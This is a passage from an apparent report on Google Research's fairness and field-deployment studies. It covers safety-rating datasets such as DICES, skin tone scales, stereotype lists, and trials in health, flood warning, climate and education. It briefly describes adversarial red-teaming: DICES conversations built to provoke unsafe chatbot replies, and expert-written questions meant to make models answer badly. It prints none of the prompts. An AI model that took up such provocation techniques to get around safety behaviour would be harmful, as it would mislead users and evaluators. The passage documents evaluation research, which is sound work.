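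Nearly all the interviewees also brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows, as a remedy. Depending on the policy, reservations set aside 30 to 80 percent of places for Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, and for Adivasis, women and other groups. Unlike equality of opportunity, which has its roots in American law and philosophy, a quota fixes a group's share of places whatever a model predicts about each applicant. An Indian court or ministry might therefore judge a model by a test that an American one would reject.

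Adjusting a model to local conditions can still go wrong. A face recognition service that police used in eight Indian states tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on photos of film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned and able-bodied. Even a well-adjusted model doesn't solve the problem of appeals. One interviewee said that if a central server stops someone's welfare payment, the person doesn't know what went wrong or whom to ask. Sambasivan's team therefore warned that making models fair by local standards could be "window dressing" unless affected communities also gained some power over the systems.

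The evidence is indirect because experts spoke on behalf of the communities. The interviews were in English, which only about 10 percent of Indians understand, and the researchers disclosed that they all came from privileged classes or castes. Internet access has also spread since 2020, so less than half the population is now missing from online data. These weaknesses matter less for the main argument, because a single well-documented case of women repaying loans under men's names is enough to show that records don't always correspond to people, though it takes a survey to show how many records are wrong.

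### How a majority vote hides a disagreement

Interviews can identify the groups that a safety test should cover. To measure how much those groups disagree, researchers need many people to judge the same items. Chatbot developers have usually relied on a few paid raters per reply, as Google did when it counted 95 percent of LaMDA's replies as safe.

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo and colleagues collected far more ratings of each conversation. The larger of two sets has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters were 173 people in the United States and India, balanced by gender and country, and each question received 72 answers on average, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data. For the smaller set, 123 people in the United States, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, judged 350 conversations. The questions covered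 harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of the safety policy.

Raters could answer yes, no or unsure. In one conversation, a person tells the chatbot they are fine, and the chatbot replies that the person doesn't have to talk if they don't want to. Some readers would find that considerate, and others dismissive towards someone who may be in distress. Neither reading is a mistake, so using more careful raters would not remove the disagreement.

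In a made-up example, a dataset keeps only the majority's answer from a panel with 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B.

| Conversation | Group A: unsafe | Group B: unsafe | All raters: unsafe | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 100 | Safe |
| 2 | 19 of 80 (24%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 of 100 | Safe |

Group B overwhelmingly finds the first conversation unsafe, while opinion on the second is the same in both groups. The two conversations have the same majority label and the same overall percentage, so a model trained on either one would learn to treat them alike.

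Even a balanced panel of 50 raters from each group, with the same opinions, would label the first conversation "safe" by majority vote, because only 5 + 40 = 45 of the 100 raters would call it unsafe. If a smaller panel has four raters from group A and one from group B, the chance of three or more "unsafe" votes is only about 4 percent. When the lone rater from group B objects, nobody can tell whether the objection is personal or common in the group.

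One alternative is to label a conversation unsafe whenever most raters in any group say so. This works only with many raters in each group. If a quarter of people in each of six groups would call a harmless conversation unsafe, then with five raters per group there is a 48 percent chance that most raters in at least one group will do so. With 20 per group, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Avoiding these false labels is a practical reason to collect so many ratings for each conversation, but the number needed also explains why few developers do so for millions of examples.

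Majority labels have hidden real differences between groups of raters. In *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, a survey of their group's work, Davani and Prabhakaran (2025) described a dataset of judgements about whether sentences were positive or negative. Raters who identified as Black agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others. Davani and Prabhakaran recommended that datasets keep each rater's answer so that developers can try several ways of combining the answers, which they can't do if only the majority vote is published. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which Aroyo co-wrote, uses DICES to demonstrate a field in which dataset creators describe their raters' backgrounds.

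### What later rating studies found

Homan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DICES, analysed data from 252 of its raters and all 1,340 of its conversations in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023). They found that South Asian women were 53 percent less likely than white men to rate a conversation safe. Davani and Prabhakaran repeat the figure without saying whether it refers to probabilities or to odds, the ratio of "safe" to "not safe" ratings. If 80 percent of white men rated a conversation safe, 38 percent of South Asian women would do so on the first reading and 65 percent on the second.

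Such estimates are based on few people. The 252 raters, spread evenly across two genders, three age groups and seven ethnic groups, come to six for each combination. The researchers used a multilevel model, which estimates a small group's views partly from those of the larger groups it belongs to. This keeps a few unusual raters from distorting the result, but so few people still can't represent South Asian women in general.

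Another of the team's methods, GRASP, tests whether a group of raters has a shared view of its own. It divides how much members agree with each other by how much they agree with everyone else, after allowing for chance. Agreement of 0.3 inside a group and 0.2 with outsiders would give a ratio of 1.5. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a rater's group reveals little about the rater's answers.

The same researchers covered more countries in D3CODE, a dataset of more than 4,500 sentences rated for offensiveness by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. The raters, averaging about 190 per country, were balanced by gender and age. Those in the Global South tended to find more of the text offensive. Participants also answered a questionnaire on moral values that psychologists had tested in many cultures. Differences in how much people valued purity and care for others statistically accounted for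 a significant part of the gap in ratings between cultures.

That result is more useful than a list of national averages because it suggests why people disagree and allows for differences within a country. It is still a correlation, and all the raters had to judge English sentences. Few people in India understand English, so the raters there probably had more education and more contact with Western media than most Indians.

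Raters paid per task may answer quickly and carelessly, so researchers remove those whose answers look unreliable. For the smaller DICES set, they excluded 19 of the 123 raters from some analyses. But a rater who often disagrees with the rest might be careless or might hold a minority view, and a strict filter would remove the people the dataset was meant to include. Good checks rely on signs that don't depend on agreement, such as answering faster than anyone could read.

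Some developers hope to replace raters with language models that imitate them. *SimBench* tested how well models do this on 20 datasets of human answers, including DICES. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100. Models had particular trouble imitating specific demographic groups, so they are least reliable as substitutes when researchers most need diverse raters.

### The Monk Skin Tone scale

Computer vision researchers have long sorted skin into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The scale has few categories for dark skin, and interviewees in the India study complained that it was not calibrated on the range of Indian skin tones. In May 2022 Google released a ten-shade scale by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk and encouraged other companies to use it.

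For *Which Skin Tone Measures Are the Most Inclusive?*, Heldreth and other Google researchers, working with Monk, asked 2,214 people in the United States how well three skin tone scales represented them. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than both the Monk scale and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty, a cosmetics brand. The difference was larger for women, people of colour and people with darker skin. The Monk scale did about as well as the Fenty palette with a quarter of the shades, which makes it much easier for raters to apply.

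The other test, reported in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), was whether raters apply the scale consistently. Schumann and colleagues collected 1,515 photos and 31 videos of people across all ten shades and compared ordinary raters' labels with an expert's. The labels agreed well, even in poor lighting, but raters from different regions differed systematically in where they drew the boundaries between shades.

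Differences between raters affect any accuracy figure split by skin tone. If a face detector often fails on the three darkest shades, and raters in one country assign fewer photos to those shades than raters in another, the same detector will receive different scores in the two countries. Schumann's team therefore recommended using several raters for each photo, drawn from more than one region. The survey measured whether Americans felt represented by the scale, but it didn't test whether developers who use the scale build better products, as Google's use of the survey might suggest.

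### Stereotypes that outsiders don't know

Researchers need a list of stereotypes to test whether a language model repeats them, and most lists described prejudices found in the United States. English speakers make up less than a fifth of the world's population, but by some estimates more than 90 percent of the text used to train large language models is in English, according to Innovators Under 35's *Sunipa Dev*, a profile of a Google Research scientist who works on this problem.

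Dev, Akshita Jha and colleagues built a broader list, *SeeGULL* (2023), in three steps:

1. They gave PaLM and GPT-3 examples of known stereotypes, each a pair such as a nationality and an adjective, and had the models generate many more.
2. They kept the pairs whose two halves the models associated most strongly.
3. They asked people from the region concerned whether each pair was a stereotype in their society, and had raters score how offensive it was.

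The result covers groups from 178 countries and from states within India and the United States. For some groups, the team also asked raters in North America about the same pairs. Their answers differed from those of people living in the groups' own regions, so a company that used only North American raters would miss some local stereotypes and test for others that hardly anyone there holds.

Using models to generate the candidates made it possible to cover so many countries, but it limits the list to associations the models had learned, mostly from English text. A prejudice that people express only in Marathi or Swahili might never appear. Three raters judged each pair, enough to remove nonsense but too few to measure how common a stereotype is. An expanded version in 2024 added 20 languages and 25,861 stereotypes, with raters in 23 regions.

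For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023), Dev and others worked with communities in India to collect stereotypes about caste, region and other identities, and added more than 1,000 to those already on record. This method is slower and covers one country at a time, but it is better at the main goal, finding stereotypes that existing lists miss.

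### The Roundtable, the Impact Lab and language communities

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the questions, but the Equitable AI Research Roundtable gave outsiders more influence over them. It brings Google staff together with specialists in law, education and social justice from organisations such as PolicyLink, the Education Trust–West and Emory University's law school. The Impact Lab, a team of social scientists and other researchers within Google's responsible AI group, ran the Roundtable and described it in 2023.

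Jamila Smith-Loud and colleagues evaluated the Roundtable and reported that it widened the expertise available to developers and helped both sides learn. The co-authors included Roundtable members and the Google staff who organised it, so the paper is the participants' own account of a process they valued. It contains no count of the recommendations Google accepted or rejected, which would have been the simplest evidence of influence.

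In 2025 Google Research launched a community platform for collecting data in under-represented languages. Matias listed it among the year's achievements but gave no results. It is probably the Amplify Initiative, which published a pilot that year. For the pilot, Google worked with local researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. Through an Android app, 155 experts, including doctors, bankers and human rights advocates, wrote 8,091 questions intended to make a language model give bad answers. The questions were in seven languages, including Luganda, Swahili and Chichewa.

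Experts can ask questions that a translator would not think of, such as one based on a local health rumour. The pilot shows that collecting such questions is feasible, but it did not compare models before and after training on them. The contributors were also professionals with smartphones, so their questions are weak evidence of what a farmer who has never used a chatbot would ask.

Control over community data can matter as much as the amount collected. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, worked with Google to collect 600 hours of African American English speech to improve speech recognition for its speakers. The university owns the recordings and decides who may use them. Communities that give their data directly to a company usually have no such control.

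Google Research's latest language project, Language Explorer, is an interactive map of more than 7,000 languages that shows each one's number of speakers, writing systems and risk of extinction. Google Research's *Exploring the world's languages with Language Explorer* presented it on 9 November 2026 in connection with an exhibition in Berlin. The site was already online in January, when Google Maps Mania's *Meet Language Explorer* (2026) reviewed it.

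Google Research's *Language Explorer* uses data from 19 existing sources rather than a new survey. The team combined them into an open dataset called LinguaMeta, according to the site. Speakers can report errors through a feedback link, and anyone can trace a figure to its source. The map omits signed languages, and so leaves out many deaf communities. It can help researchers decide where to collect data next, but speaker counts don't measure how well a model understands a language.

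### Whether any model changed

LaMDA's fine-tuning showed that raters' judgements can change a model measurably. There is much less evidence that studies of disagreement between groups have this effect. Davani and Prabhakaran described simulations in which they used GRASP to identify groups with distinct views, then drew more raters from them. The panel caught more of the safety problems that minority groups had flagged, with no loss of overall precision. They also described models that predict each group's answer separately. In the earlier example, such a model could estimate 10 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B, and so mark the conversation as contested. They named no product that uses either method.

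Better ratings can show where groups disagree, but Google still has to decide how a model should respond. Davani and Prabhakaran doubted that a model should always adopt local values, and suggested that universal principles such as human rights should sometimes take priority. If most people in a region accept insults against a minority there, a chatbot that adopts their values would harm that minority.

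The Monk scale has the clearest link to products. When Google released the scale, it said it had added a skin tone filter to image searches about beauty and had used the scale to evaluate new photo filters. Google also says volunteers' contributions helped it add 110 languages to Google Translate in 2024, and that Afar, a language of Djibouti, Eritrea and Ethiopia, received the most contributions. Google is the only source for these claims, and it has not published comparisons showing how much the scale or the volunteers improved the results.

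Google's *Building for everyone* reports that more than 2,000 employees test products and give feedback, and that they have influenced over 200 products and features. These volunteers all work for one company, have good jobs and know an unusual amount about technology, so they are a poor sample of users. They can still contribute experience that the designers lack. For example, blind and low-vision employees worked with the Pixel team on a camera feature that helps people who cannot see the screen take a selfie.

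## Field studies in health, flood warning and education

Many people Google Research hopes to help have slower internet connections than the employees who test its products, so its researchers have also tried systems in Thai clinics, Indian villages and commercial aircraft. A system that is accurate in the laboratory can still fail there. A model that detects eye disease, for example, helps a patient only if a nurse can take a clear photo and the patient then reaches a doctor who can treat the disease.

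These projects differ in what their designs can establish.

| Design | What the researchers do | Google systems tested this way | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Assign people, villages or flights by chance and compare the results | Flood alerts, contrail avoidance, an AI textbook | Whether the result holds elsewhere |
| Randomised simulation | Do the same with actors | AMIE, the medical chat system | How sick people would respond |
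| Prospective study | Run the system on new patients and check its answers | Eye, tuberculosis and pregnancy scans | Whether patients end up healthier |
| Test on past data | Score the system on stored records | The first eye study, the flood model | Whether it works with local staff and equipment |
| Coverage count | Count the people a service could reach | Flood and monsoon forecasts | Whether anyone used it |

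### Eye disease: from stored photos to Thai clinics

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can eventually lead to blindness. Early treatment usually prevents the blindness, so people with diabetes need regular photos of the back of the eye and someone qualified to grade them. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, which the medical journal JAMA published in 2016, Varun Gulshan, Lily Peng and colleagues trained a neural network to grade these photos. They used 128,175 photos, each with three to seven grades from a group of 54 American eye doctors.

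The researchers tested the model on two other sets of photos, from 4,997 and 874 patients, and used the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer. For two cut-offs, they reported the model's sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of diseased eyes it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy eyes it clears.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity, first set (%) | Specificity, first set (%) | Sensitivity, second set (%) | Specificity, second set (%) |
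|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 90.3 | 98.1 | 87.0 | 98.5 |
| Few missed cases | 97.5 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 93.9 |

In the first set, 7.8 percent of the photos showed disease serious enough for a referral. For every 1,000 photos in that set, the second cut-off would correctly flag 76 of the 78 that showed such disease and wrongly flag 61 of the other 922, so nearly half of the referrals would be unnecessary. These figures leave out photos too poor to grade, which made up more than a tenth of the first set.

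Photo quality became the main problem when clinics in Thailand used Google's system to detect diabetic retinopathy from eye photos. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics between November 2018 and August 2019. Nurses had been sending photos to an eye specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, but the system could return one during the patient's visit.

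In the first six months, however, the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photos as too poor to grade. Only two clinics had a room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils, which makes a clear photo easier to take. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photos in which they could see healthy parts of the eye. Under the study's rules, every patient with a rejected photo had to see a specialist, often at a hospital an hour's drive away.

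Uploads were also slow. At one clinic each photo took 60 to 90 seconds, and at another a two-hour internet failure cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. One nurse estimated that 40 to 50 percent of patients declined to take part because they feared having to travel to the hospital.

As a rough illustration, if 100 patients need treatment and 45 decline the screening, raising the model's sensitivity from 90 to 97 percent would find about four more of the remaining 55. Persuading half of those who declined would find about 20 more, even at 90 percent sensitivity. The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist first looked at the rejected photos and the patient's records, which spared some people the trip.

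Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, including Google researchers, reported a larger prospective study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. The system screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics for sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4 percent of the cases, while specialists grading the same photos found 84.8 percent, and specificity was about 95 percent for both. This is strong evidence that the model stayed accurate in ordinary clinics. But 2,412 patients, nearly a third, received a referral, some only because of a poor photo or weak eyesight. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the system, so it couldn't show whether fewer people went blind.

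The most recent evidence comes from a check of the system during routine use in India, a kind of check most models do not receive after launch. In 2025, Arthur Brant and colleagues reported on a sample of about 4,500 of the more than 600,000 patients the system had screened at 45 sites. They found that it had a sensitivity of 97.0 percent and a specificity of 96.4 percent for severe disease.

The best evidence on whether instant results get more people to treatment comes from a randomised trial in Rwanda that used a different company's software. In that trial, which Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues published in 2022, 275 patients who needed a referral got their result either immediately from the AI or days later from a human grader. Within a month, 51.5 percent of those with immediate results had gone to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6 percent of those who waited.

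### Tuberculosis: more cases found, more false alarms

Many places also lack radiologists to read the chest X-rays that health workers can use to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. TechTarget reported that in a test on stored X-rays, Google's model had a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 79 percent, compared with 75 percent and 84 percent for radiologists.

If 50 of 1,000 people screened have tuberculosis, the model would detect 44 of them and refer 200 healthy people for a laboratory test. The radiologists would detect 37 or 38 and refer 152 healthy people. Using the model would therefore find six or seven more patients but send 48 more healthy people for testing, which is worthwhile if the laboratory has the capacity but not if it already has a backlog.

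In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024) tested the model on new patients in Zambia, where both tuberculosis and HIV are common. They recruited 1,978 adults who had symptoms, lived with a tuberculosis patient or had recently learned that they had HIV. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical research summary service, the final study included 1,827 people. The model was again more sensitive and less specific than the radiologists. It met the World Health Organization's 70 percent specificity target for a test of this kind but missed the 90 percent sensitivity target.

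How the model compares with radiologists depends partly on the cut-off. At a balanced setting, it was no worse than they were on either measure, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise detecting TB in Zambia*. It also performed about as well as products already on the market, so Google has added another capable tool rather than a new ability. The model in the study ran in the cloud, and Nsala Sanjase, one of the researchers, pointed out that many rural clinics in Zambia have neither digital X-ray machines nor internet access.

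ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled TB Screening and Diagnosis in Zambia* as an observational study. The researchers compared the model's answers with the patients' true condition, which is the right way to measure accuracy. To learn whether the model gets patients treated sooner, they would have to give it to some clinics and not others.

A company or hospital also needs a regulator's approval before it can use such a model on patients. An undated Google page describes work with Apollo Radiology International in India, which was then still seeking approval. A team in Pretoria has gone further with Nexus AI, a device that is built on Google's X-ray model and carries the European CE mark. It highlights suspicious areas in as little as 45 seconds and leaves the decision to the clinician, according to Google's *Meet the Pretoria team using AI to spot lung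 disease*. The CE mark means the device meets European requirements, but it isn't evidence that patients in South Africa fare better. Google Research published another post, *Bringing foundational models to the front lines of TB screening*, on 23 October 2026.

### Ultrasound scans by beginners

Doctors need to know how far a pregnancy has advanced to judge whether a baby is growing normally or is about to be born too early. An ultrasound scan can show this, but it normally requires a trained sonographer, who moves the probe while watching the screen for the right view. Google's researchers have removed the need to interpret the screen by using blind sweeps, in which the operator moves the probe across the abdomen along three vertical and three horizontal fixed lines. A model then estimates the age of the pregnancy from the recording.

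*A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (2022) describes a model trained only on ultrasound sweeps by professional sonographers in Zambia and the United States, then tested on sweeps by beginners with eight hours of training. The model runs on a phone without an internet connection, which avoids the main technical problem of the Thai clinics, and it scores the quality of each sweep for the operator.

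A study led by Angelica Willis of Google Research, published in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2026, tested a similar model on 385 pregnant women in Chicago and Nairobi. Five people with no ultrasound experience did the sweeps. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reported that the model's average error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi. GadgetBond's *Google AI ultrasound matches expert sonographer accuracy in study* (2026) reproduced figures showing an average error of 4.18 days across both cities, against 4.48 for the standard method.

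The lead of 0.3 days is about seven hours, too little to matter to a doctor. The study aimed only to show that the model was as good as the standard method, which Willis and colleagues defined in advance as having an error at most one day larger. The model easily met this condition.

Training probably helped too. The two operators in Chicago received a handout, verbal instructions and a short demonstration, and the model rejected 7.9 percent of their sweeps. The three in Nairobi had six hours of practice, and the model rejected 1.8 percent of theirs. With so few operators, the difference might come from the individuals rather than the training. Willis's team also adapted the model using scans from 120 other women in Chicago, so a new site might need some local data or at least a local test.

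*Ask a Scientist*, an October 2026 post on Google's blog, presented blind sweeps as a way to get more people the scans they need (Lanquist, 2026). The study measured accuracy, not access to scans. The researchers listed obstacles that better software won't remove, such as unreliable electricity and fragile equipment.

More scans may not lead to better outcomes. In 2018, Robert Goldenberg and colleagues reported on a randomised trial of ordinary ultrasound in five poorer countries, including Kenya and Zambia. Offering scans at local clinics did not reduce deaths or serious complications among mothers and babies. An AI version would be cheaper to staff, but women whose scans showed a problem would still need a hospital that could treat them.

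### AMIE: actors, then patients

AMIE, which Google Research built with Google DeepMind, is a language model that asks patients questions and suggests diagnoses. Transcripts of real consultations are scarce and full of gaps, so the developers also trained the model on simulated ones. One copy of the model played the doctor, another played the patient, and a third criticised the doctor's questions. The doctor copy then tried again, and the improved conversations became training data. Before each reply, AMIE summarises the information it has, drafts a response and revises the draft.

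Tao Tu and colleagues tested AMIE in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. They played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including empathy.

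The setting favoured AMIE, as the researchers acknowledged. Doctors rarely consult by live text chat, and a language model can write a long, considerate reply in seconds. In the 2026 video test, the actors preferred the human doctors for rapport, which also suggests that text chat had helped AMIE. The 32 measures overlap, so AMIE's lead on 30 of them is weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be.

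In June 2026 Google announced another *Nature* paper on AMIE, this one about treatment over several visits. It compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 scenarios, again simulated with actors, and specialists judged AMIE's plans at least as good as the doctors'.

The 98 patients in the 2025 field study brought their own complaints. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers checked the patients' medical records for the final diagnosis. AMIE had included it in its list of possible diagnoses in 90 percent of cases, and in its first three suggestions in 75 percent. Evaluators who didn't know which work was AMIE's and which was the doctors' rated the diagnoses about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison favored the doctors, who could examine their patients and had known many of them for years, but they would have the same advantages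 in any real clinic.

Matias wrote in May 2026 that Google and Included Health, an American telehealth company, had launched a national study of care with AI, and that Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston was testing whether AMIE could take a patient's history before a visit. He gave no results for either study.

Matias did report on two studies of Google's health apps, both much larger than the AMIE trials. In one, 13,917 Fitbit users discussed their symptoms with experimental AI agents. Clinicians who compared lists of possible diagnoses without knowing the source preferred the AI's lists about twice as often as lists that other clinicians made from the same conversations. Those other clinicians couldn't ask the users questions, and asking questions is much of a doctor's skill. Although Matias called the study randomised, every participant he described talked to an AI agent, so the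 random assignment can show which agent was better but not whether people were better off with one.

In the other study, 1,779 people used a system to prepare for a doctor's visit, and 15 percent more of them felt better prepared with it than with ordinary chatbots. The study measured how people felt before the visit, and neither study followed the participants' health.

### Floods on rivers without gauges

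Weather forecasters can often predict heavy rain, but the height of a river also depends on the soil, the snow and the shape of the land. Engineers usually adjust a flood model to each river using years of readings from a gauge, an instrument that measures the river's level or flow. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and poor countries, where floods kill the most people, have the fewest.

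Grey Nearing, Deborah Cohen and colleagues tackled this in *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Their model is a recurrent network, the design that the Transformer replaced in translation. It suits rivers because its hidden state, updated each day, can track something like the water stored in the ground. The forecast takes three steps:

1. The network processes the past year's weather for a river basin, day by day, along with fixed facts such as the basin's size, slope and soil.
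2. A second network starts from the resulting state and uses the weather forecast for the next seven days.
3. For each of those days, the model gives a probability distribution for the river's flow, so it can express how uncertain it is.

The researchers trained one network on data from 5,680 gauges, which lets it learn, for instance, how steep basins with clay soil respond to rain. It can then predict the flow of a similar river that has no gauge. To test this, they left out a tenth of the gauges, trained on the rest and predicted the flow at the missing ones, repeating this until they had left out every gauge once. In a harder test, they left out whole continents and climate zones.

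The researchers scored the predictions on floods of different severity. A five-year flood has about a 20 percent chance of happening in any year. Google's forecasts for ungauged rivers five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, the same-day estimates of GloFAS, the leading European system. Google's forecasts of five-year floods were also about as accurate as, or more accurate than, GloFAS's forecasts of one-year floods.

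Five extra days of warning are very valuable to a family that has to move livestock and grain. The test was limited to past data, and the gauges used to check the predictions are concentrated in wealthier countries. Predicting which houses will flood requires a detailed map of the ground as well as a prediction of the river's flow.

No gauges measure flash floods in cities, because these floods happen in streets. To address this, Google created Groundsource, which used Gemini to extract 2.6 million flood records from 20 years of news reports. Matias wrote that forecasts trained on these records are now on Flood Hub, Google's free flood website. Newspapers report floods in some cities more fully than in others, so the forecasts may be weakest where few reporters work.

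### 700 million people or two billion

Google has published two figures for how many people its river forecasts cover. The first, 700 million people in 100 countries, dates from late 2024 and still appears in a Google text from 2026. In December 2025 and again in May 2026, Matias gave a figure of two billion people in 150 countries "for the most significant riverine flood events".

That qualification probably explains most of the gap. Google expanded the service in 2025, and the added countries seem to have forecasts only for the worst floods. The smaller figure probably covers places where Google also trusts the model for less severe floods. Google hasn't published an explanation of the difference, so this is an inference. Both figures count people who live where a forecast exists, whether or not they received a warning or acted on it.

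A randomised trial in the Indian state of Bihar gives better evidence of benefit. In *Forecasting Fate* (2024), Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande studied villages where a local organisation trained volunteers to pass on Google's flood alerts door to door. Compared with people in villages that had no volunteers, people there were about 50 percent more likely to receive a warning before the water arrived, and their self-reported medical costs after the flood were about 30 percent lower. Google's forecasts existed for both groups, so the gain came from the volunteers. The trial did not test how accurate the alerts were.

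Warnings also work better when people can afford to act on them. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, the UN's World Food Programme used a GloFAS forecast to send about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that had missed the payment for administrative reasons. Recipients were also more likely to have moved people and animals to safety. Comparing these groups gives weaker evidence than random assignment would. Google's model now beats GloFAS, so the study suggests that money and organisation can make even an ordinary forecast useful.

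### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who sow just before a dry spell can lose their seed. Matias reported that in 2025 India's agriculture ministry and the University of Chicago used Google's NeuralGCM to forecast the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead, and sent the forecasts to 38 million farmers. NeuralGCM calculates the large movements of the atmosphere with the standard equations of physics and uses neural networks for what those equations miss at that scale, such as clouds. It needs much less computing power than an ordinary climate model, so a university can run it many times. The ministry combined NeuralGCM's output with an AI model from Europe's weather centre and more than a century of Indian rainfall records.

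The ministry's own telephone survey found that between 31 and 52 percent of farmers in the states of Bihar and Madhya Pradesh had changed their plans, mostly for when to prepare the land or sow. Nobody surveyed a comparable group who hadn't received the message. Farmers adjust their plans to the weather every year, so the survey can't show how many would have made the same change without the message. It also can't show whether their harvests improved.

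An earlier trial suggests that forecasts affect farmers' decisions. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues randomly chose which of 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana would be offered a monsoon forecast a month or more ahead. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on seed and fertiliser. The forecast came from a different model but gave the same kind of information. The trial makes it likely that many of the 38 million benefited, though by how much is unknown.

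### Contrails: a result that satellites can check

Contrails are the streaks of ice cloud that aircraft leave in cold, humid air. They trap heat, and by some estimates cause about a third of aviation's warming effect. A pilot can often avoid making one by flying slightly higher or lower, if a forecast shows where the humid layers are.

Google Research tested such forecasts with American Airlines, and Aaron Sonabend-W and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Feasibility Test of Per-Flight Contrail Avoidance in Commercial Aviation*. They randomly assigned flights either to avoid the predicted layers or to fly as usual, then looked for contrails in satellite images. Flights that tried to avoid the layers produced 64 percent fewer contrails. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time. In its first announcement, in 2023, Google reported a 54 percent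 reduction across 70 test flights.

The adjusted flights burned 2 percent more fuel. Carbon dioxide from that fuel stays in the air for centuries, while a contrail lasts hours, so the net benefit depends on the time span considered. An airline could improve the balance by adjusting only the few flights that would create the most warming. The trial measured contrails and did not directly estimate effects on temperature, but its design is among the strongest in Google's climate work because satellite images give an objective result.

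Google plans two larger trials. In August 2026 it announced Operation Blue Skies, which will test contrail avoidance with the UK across a whole airspace, and in September it announced a trial on Cathay Pacific's longest flights. Unlike tests on single flights, airspace-wide tests require air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart while several of them change height to avoid the same layer.

### Learn Your Way and an AI tutor

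Learn Your Way is a Google experiment that rewrites a textbook chapter for each student. The student chooses a school grade and an interest, such as basketball, and the system adapts the text and its examples to match. It presents the material in several forms, including narrated slides, an audio lesson and a mind map, and adds quizzes throughout. Matias reported that students who used it scored 11 percentage points higher on retention tests, but did not give the number of students.

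Google's researchers tested Learn Your Way with 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. They randomly assigned half to Learn Your Way and half to an ordinary digital reader, and both groups studied the same chapter on the adolescent brain for up to 40 minutes. The Learn Your Way group scored about nine points higher on a test immediately afterwards. Three to five days later, it averaged 78 percent, compared with 67 percent for the other group.

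Random assignment makes this fair evidence that the tool helped those students with that chapter, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is typical of a school test, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. The trial also can't show which feature mattered. Answering questions about a text improves memory of it, and only one group had quizzes built into the lesson. A digital reader with the same quizzes might have closed much of the gap at far lower cost than a personalised textbook.

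In a 2025 trial in five British secondary schools, Google and Eedi, a company that runs an online maths platform, assigned 165 students to get help from either a human tutor or LearnLM when they made a mistake. When students moved on to the next topic, those helped by LearnLM solved the first new problem 66.2 percent of the time, against 60.7 percent for those with a human tutor. The gap is small for a study of this size, and human tutors checked every LearnLM message before a student could read it. They approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change, which suggests that one tutor could supervise several conversations at once.

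## The 2020–21 dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In November 2020, managers told five Google researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take their names off it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team, demanded an explanation, and two weeks later she no longer worked at Google. In February 2021 Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had helped write the paper. Emails from both sides became public, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most of Google's decisions about what its researchers may publish.

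### What the paper argues

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big. The paper appeared that March at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. None of its four listed authors gave Google as an affiliation. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington, Gebru listed her non-profit group Black in AI, and Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In lecture slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited three more people, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all Google researchers.

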